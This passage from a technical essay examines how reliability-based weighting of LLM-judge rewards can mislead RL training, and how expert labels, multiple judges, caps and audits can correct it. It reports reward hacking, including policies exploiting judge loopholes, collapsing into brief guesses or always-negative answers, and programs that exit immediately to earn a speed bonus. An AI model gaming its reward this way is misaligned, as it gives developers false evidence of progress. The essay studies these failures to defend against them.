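| 5 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.95 |

With one score per answer and equal value weights, the measured Z's give the biased domain 65% of the total weight. The correct multipliers would give it 32%, so the measured Z's rank the two domains in the wrong order. Scoring each answer more times increases the error for the biased domain, because it pushes the measured Z towards 1 while the correct multiplier can never exceed 0.25. Rescoring more answers makes the estimate of Z more precise but doesn't remove the error.

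The correct multiplier equals the measured Z times T/(T + E), the share of the repeatable differences that reflect real quality. In the example this share is 0.25, but it can't be estimated from the judge's scores alone.

Bias may also be related to quality. If longer answers tend to be better, a preference for length does less damage than the formula implies. If a judge rewards confident wording and the confident answers tend to be worse, its scores may be unrelated or negatively related to quality. The domain should then get no positive weight, as when a checker has a negative J.

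### Judges that agree with themselves

A developer can make almost any judge more consistent by using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token instead of sampling one according to its probability. When *RAR²* switched its judge to greedy decoding, the verdicts became more stable, but agreement with experts was over 15% lower than when the judge sampled normally and reasoned at length.

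Part of the reason may be that greedy decoding turns slight leanings into firm verdicts. If a judge passes one answer 55% of the time and another 45% of the time, greedy decoding might always pass the first and always fail the second. Rescoring would then show a large, perfectly repeatable difference between two answers that the judge could barely tell apart. (Real verdicts follow a chain of reasoning, so the effect is less mechanical than this.)

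Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, looked for judges that were consistent but biased. They had 21 judges from nine providers choose between pairs of answers on three benchmarks, and collected about 541,000 judgments. For 16 of the judges, they measured consistency by repeating each comparison three to five times, and position bias by showing each pair in both orders. A judge without position bias picks the first answer half the time.

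Two judges were extremely consistent but clearly biased. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, yet it favoured one position 69% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.988 and 62.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less consistent, at 0.977, but it did much better on JudgeBench, whose labels mark the objectively correct answer. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.84, compared with 0.29 for Qwen 3 8B. Weighting the judges by consistency would still have ranked Qwen 3 8B above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

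This happened with only two of the 16 judges, so it isn't the normal case. Position bias is also among the easier faults to fix, since a developer can show the judge every pair in both orders, and it can't arise when a judge sees one answer at a time. The study gives more reason to worry about assuming that a judge validated in one domain will work in another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench.

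*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested scores for single answers, which is closer to how a rubric reward works. A small GPT-2 model wrote three answers to each of 100 questions. Nine people scored every answer from 0 to 100, and two small judge models each scored every answer three times using a written rubric. LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%. But their scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen.

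The correlations also varied a lot by subject:

| Questions | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual knowledge | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Instruction following | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Reasoning | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Writing | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Each row covers only 60 answers, so the smaller differences may be chance. The human scores are unlikely to be the problem, because the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. Ethical dilemmas would produce far less agreement, so GPT-2's answers were probably bad in obvious ways. Both judges are weak by current standards, so the size of the gap may not carry over to better judges.

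The two judges' scores correlated at 0.531 with each other, but at only 0.275 and 0.340 with the human scores. If the judges' errors had been unrelated, their scores would have correlated at about 0.09 (0.275 × 0.340). Most of their agreement therefore came from something other than quality as the raters saw it.

### How training makes the error grow

All these tests use a fixed set of answers, but in training the policy shifts towards whatever answers the judge scores highly. Suppose it learns to write answers that score two standard deviations above its current average. With the biased judge from the first example and normal distributions, the score rises by 4.1 points. On average, 1.0 of those points is real improvement, 2.9 are bias and 0.2 are noise.

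The true reward still rises in that example. It falls once the features the judge rewards start to make answers worse, for instance when an answer becomes so long that a patient misses the warning in it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports such a fall in a model trained for clinical consultations. The training reward added up criteria about what an answer covers, and coverage rose by five points. Appropriateness, scored on physicians' criteria that were left out of training, fell by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. The same judge scored both sets of criteria, so the gap came from which criteria the reward included. When judges from two model families compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the original model's, one in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all.

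*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured how a judge's mistakes increase during training. It trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics and checked the judge against a panel of three stronger models. Every 25 steps, it took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The medical model's score on HealthBench peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain.

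Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical verdicts. An audit at that point would have looked fairly reassuring, because the policy had not yet learned which flawed answers the judge would accept. The loopholes it found were ordinary. In 36% of the mistaken credits, the judge accepted an answer that met only some of a criterion's several requirements.

A better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, largely prevented the growth. The panel rejected 15% to 21% of new credits in medicine and 19% to 28% in science, with no upward trend. But judges without a rubric still preferred the model from before training, because the trained model's answers were less factually correct, concise and relevant, qualities the rubrics didn't cover well enough.

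### When a perfectly reliable reward takes over

*Multi-Reward Hacking*, by Li and colleagues, shows that a reward can cause damage even when it is free of noise and error. They trained models on mathematics with a reward for correct answers plus a bonus that a program could check without error. The bonus went to answers under 200 tokens in one version and to answers with a negative final number in the other, although only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. Both bonuses would have a Z of 1 in any group where the answers differ.

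The table gives the percentage of held-out problems that a model solved in at least one of four attempts:

| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B, bonus for brevity | Qwen3-1.7B, bonus for negative answers | Qwen3-4B, bonus for brevity | Qwen3-4B, bonus for negative answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 14.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 48.1 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
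| Correctness and bonus, equal weights | 13.8 | 2.6 | 22.0 | 4.1 |
| 90% correctness, 10% bonus | 20.2 | 4.0 | 21.3 | 61.6 |
| Trusted anchor | 45.3 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 63.2 |

With equal weights and a bonus for brevity, both models ended up writing nine-token answers that were essentially guesses. With the other bonus, almost every final answer was negative. Similarly, when programs earned a bonus for finishing within three milliseconds, Qwen3-1.7B learned to write programs that exit immediately, and it solved none of the test problems.

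A simple model explains the takeover. Suppose one way of answering always earns the bonus but is correct 10% of the time, while another earns the bonus 10% of the time but is correct 91% of the time. With equal weights on the bonus and correctness, the first earns an average reward of 0.55 and the second 0.505. The policy should therefore settle on the first, and Li and colleagues prove that under idealized GRPO it does so from any starting point.

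A 10% weight on the bonus can still fail under GRPO, although by the same arithmetic it should solve the problem, with averages of 0.19 and 0.83. The failure comes from hard problems, where every answer in a group can be wrong. The rewards then differ only in the bonus, and GRPO's normalization cancels the bonus's small weight. On Qwen3-1.7B, every bonus weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually led to nearly 100% negative answers, and a smaller weight only delayed this. On Qwen3-4B, a weight of 0.1 was safe with one bonus but not with the other.

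Their defence makes the bonus conditional on a trusted reward, which they call the anchor. To choose the anchor, they train a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and take the reward that moves the model least from its starting point. The combined reward for one bonus is then

anchor × (1 + λ × bonus) / (1 + λ)

With λ at 1, a correct and brief answer earns 1, a correct and long one earns 0.5, and a wrong one earns nothing however brief it is. The drift test picked correctness in every setting. On Qwen3-4B, answers were 44% shorter than with correctness alone, but the share of problems solved was about five points lower.

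The method doesn't transfer directly to whole domains. An ethics reward can't be made conditional on a mathematics reward, because the two score answers to different prompts. Within the ethics domain, a developer could make the rubric score conditional on a check they trust, such as one for answers that encourage self-harm. Choosing the anchor by drift would be risky, because a reward that matches the model's existing moral views would change the model very little, whether or not those views are sound. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward.

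### Correcting the weight with expert labels

The most direct remedy is to add the missing error term, E, to the formula for Z. It takes a set of answers scored by both experts and the judge, with several answers to each prompt. The developer doesn't have to estimate T and E separately. Within prompts, the slope of a regression of the experts' scores on the judge's scores is already the correct multiplier:

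multiplier = covariance of expert and judge scores / variance of judge scores

Random errors by the experts only make this slope less precise, but errors they share with the judge bias it. If both overrate long answers, for example, the regression will treat their preference for length as quality.

Raw agreement is a poor substitute for the slope. On MT-Bench, a judge that agreed with people 85% of the time had a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.48, according to Norman and colleagues.

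The corrected multiplier limits a bad reward's influence but doesn't change which behavior it reinforces. At a weight of 0.24, the biased judge still produces three points of bias for every point of real improvement, only more slowly. Correcting the scores would be better. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) does this by recalibrating a judge on many groups of answers at once, such as long answers or answers from models in the judge's own family. The method can also reduce biases that nobody has named, if the representation it uses for answers captures them. It made judges' predictions more accurate on benchmarks of paired answers, but those tests didn't include training a policy on the corrected judge.

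Expert labels can also correct a judge's average. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard estimate:

corrected pass rate = judge's pass rate − average of (judge's verdict − expert's verdict)

The first term uses all the judged answers and the second uses only those with expert labels. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to measures of ranking quality. The correction helps track a policy's real progress, but it doesn't change the advantages, because GRPO already removes the average amount by which a judge scores too high.

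A judge saves the fewest expert labels where it is least accurate. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and half the answers are right. With 200 expert labels and 10,000 judged answers, the corrected pass rate has a margin of error of 6.7 percentage points, compared with 6.9 from the 200 labels alone. If the judge rejected only 2% of right answers and accepted only 2% of wrong ones, the margin would fall to 2.2 points. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

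### How many labels ethics would need, and from whom

The number of labels depends mainly on how much the experts disagree. The table applies the standard error of a regression slope to the biased judge, whose correct multiplier is 0.24. It assumes four answers per prompt, with one person rating all four, and a 95% margin of error:

| Variance of a single expert's error, relative to the true differences | Ratings for a margin of 0.10 | Ratings for a margin of 0.05 |
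| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (experts never err) | 90 | 370 |
| 1 | 210 | 850 |
| 10.5 | 1,360 | 5,430 |

The last row uses the disagreement among the five raters who scored the advice about a dying relative, corrected for how generously each person scores. At five minutes per rating, an invented figure, 1,360 ratings would take about 113 hours. Catching a gross mistake takes far fewer ratings. Around 110 would give a margin of 0.35, which is enough to tell 0.24 from 0.94 even with that much disagreement.

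A company that trains large models can easily afford an audit on this scale. But the figures apply to one judge and one version of the policy, so the company would have to repeat the audit whenever either changes much.

Choosing who should do the rating is harder. A physician's verdict on a dose can be checked against evidence. Moral philosophers are good at spotting bad arguments, but that doesn't make them authorities on whether to tell a dying relative the truth, and the people who would live with the advice may care about other things. The developer's choice of raters therefore defines the "true" reward. If all the raters share an outlook, a judge biased towards that outlook will agree with them and so appear valid.

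Human labels can be bad measurements even when the right people supply them. Chehbouni and colleagues describe research that examined twenty years of human evaluation of generated text and found vague instructions and little agreement on what the criteria meant. A judge whose scores correlate with such labels may have learned the same flaws.

A developer could first test a moral judge on cases where people with very different views agree, such as advice that encourages self-harm or helps someone defraud a parent. A small panel would be enough for this test, and a judge that fails it deserves little weight. Passing would be weaker evidence that the judge handles genuine dilemmas well. Testing those requires a broad panel, and the developer should report how the panel split. Either test would improve on Singh's experiment, in which nobody compared the moral judge's scores with human ones.

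### Adding judges

Expert labels are expensive, so a developer might add more judges and hope that their faults cancel. Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on questions about what one sentence implies about another, using the majority view of 100 people as the standard. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. (It is the Spearman-Brown formula again, with shared error in place of signal.)

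The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and its best judge 71.8%, whereas a panel of independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. Using different models does help somewhat, since their errors had an average correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges trained from the same model with different seeds.

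If nine judges each have the same variances as the biased judge, and their biases correlate at 0.391, averaging their scores raises the correct multiplier from 0.24 to 0.42. With unrelated biases it would be 0.73. Comparing two judges also gives the developer a better diagnosis than rescoring with one. Two such judges' scores would correlate at 0.51, because only the shared part of their bias counts as signal. That is about twice the correct 0.24, but rescoring with one judge gives 0.94.

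### Capping a domain's weight

A cap on every domain's share limits the damage without requiring the developer to know which reward is wrong. In the two-domain example, a cap of 50% would reduce the biased domain's share from 65% to 50%, still above the 32% it should have. The same cap would also limit the share of a mathematics domain with an excellent checker, so it does some harm even when no reward is wrong.

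Li and colleagues' results suggest that a small weight may only delay a collapse, but the comparison is imperfect. They applied their weights to the reward, so GRPO's normalization could erase them, unlike a weight on the advantages. Still, the ethics judge is the only source of reward on ethics prompts, so only the drift penalty opposes its bias there, apart from side effects of training on other domains. A cap that applies only to the advantages leaves that penalty at full strength, and so limits how far the bias moves the model rather than only slowing the movement.

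### Auditing again as the policy changes

An estimate of E describes only the sampled answers, so it can go out of date as the policy changes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for this every 20 training steps by having the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers to a separate set of prompts. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the policy is exploiting the training judge. A fixed bias in either judge would shift all of its scores equally, so it couldn't cause this divergence. The check would miss exploitation of a blind spot that both judges share, because both sets of scores would rise.

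*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a check that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the program measures how much less probable those answers are without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric. In four training runs, the measure's correlation with the panel's scores was 0.91 to 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of them. A developer can use it to decide when to stop training on a domain. It probably can't detect a gap in the rubric, because answers written to the rubric will have the same gap.

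Experts are still necessary for that, and they should compare whole answers as well as check criteria, because an audit limited to the rubric would have missed the clinical model's loss of appropriateness. It would be sensible to run the automatic checks often, call in experts when the two judges diverge, and schedule a few expert audits in case the judges never diverge.

### Whether noisy rewards still deserve less trust

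A defender of credibility weighting can reply that a noisy reward may also be biased. If a criterion is vague enough to produce inconsistent verdicts, it may well be too vague to measure the right thing, and then the low weight that a low Z gives the domain is justified.

*RAR²* provides some evidence for this. It compared the training signal with experts' labels, using four judges on two benchmarks, and in all eight comparisons agreement was 11 to 26 percentage points higher with the reliability gate on. The comparisons include the PRBench result that the gate alone can't explain, so they may overstate the gate's effect.

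Comparisons between judges don't show that more consistent judges are more accurate. GPT-6 Astra's repeated scores varied half as much as Claude Opus 5's, yet without the gate the two agreed with experts about equally often, on 81.6% and 82.9% of verdicts respectively. In Tiwari's experiment, the more consistent judge was less accurate.

A score's squared correlation with the truth can't exceed its reliability, so a low Z proves that single scores are poor evidence, but a high Z shows only that they could be good. The developer can safely treat Z as an upper limit on how much to trust a domain's scores, and should ask for expert evidence before trusting a judged domain nearly that much.

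The ceiling can also help developers decide which domains to label first when their labeling budget is limited. An undetected bias does the most harm in a domain with a high Z and a high value weight, because the formula gives that domain the most influence. An ethics domain with a low Z would normally be labeled late, but it should be labeled earlier if the developers guarantee it a minimum share.
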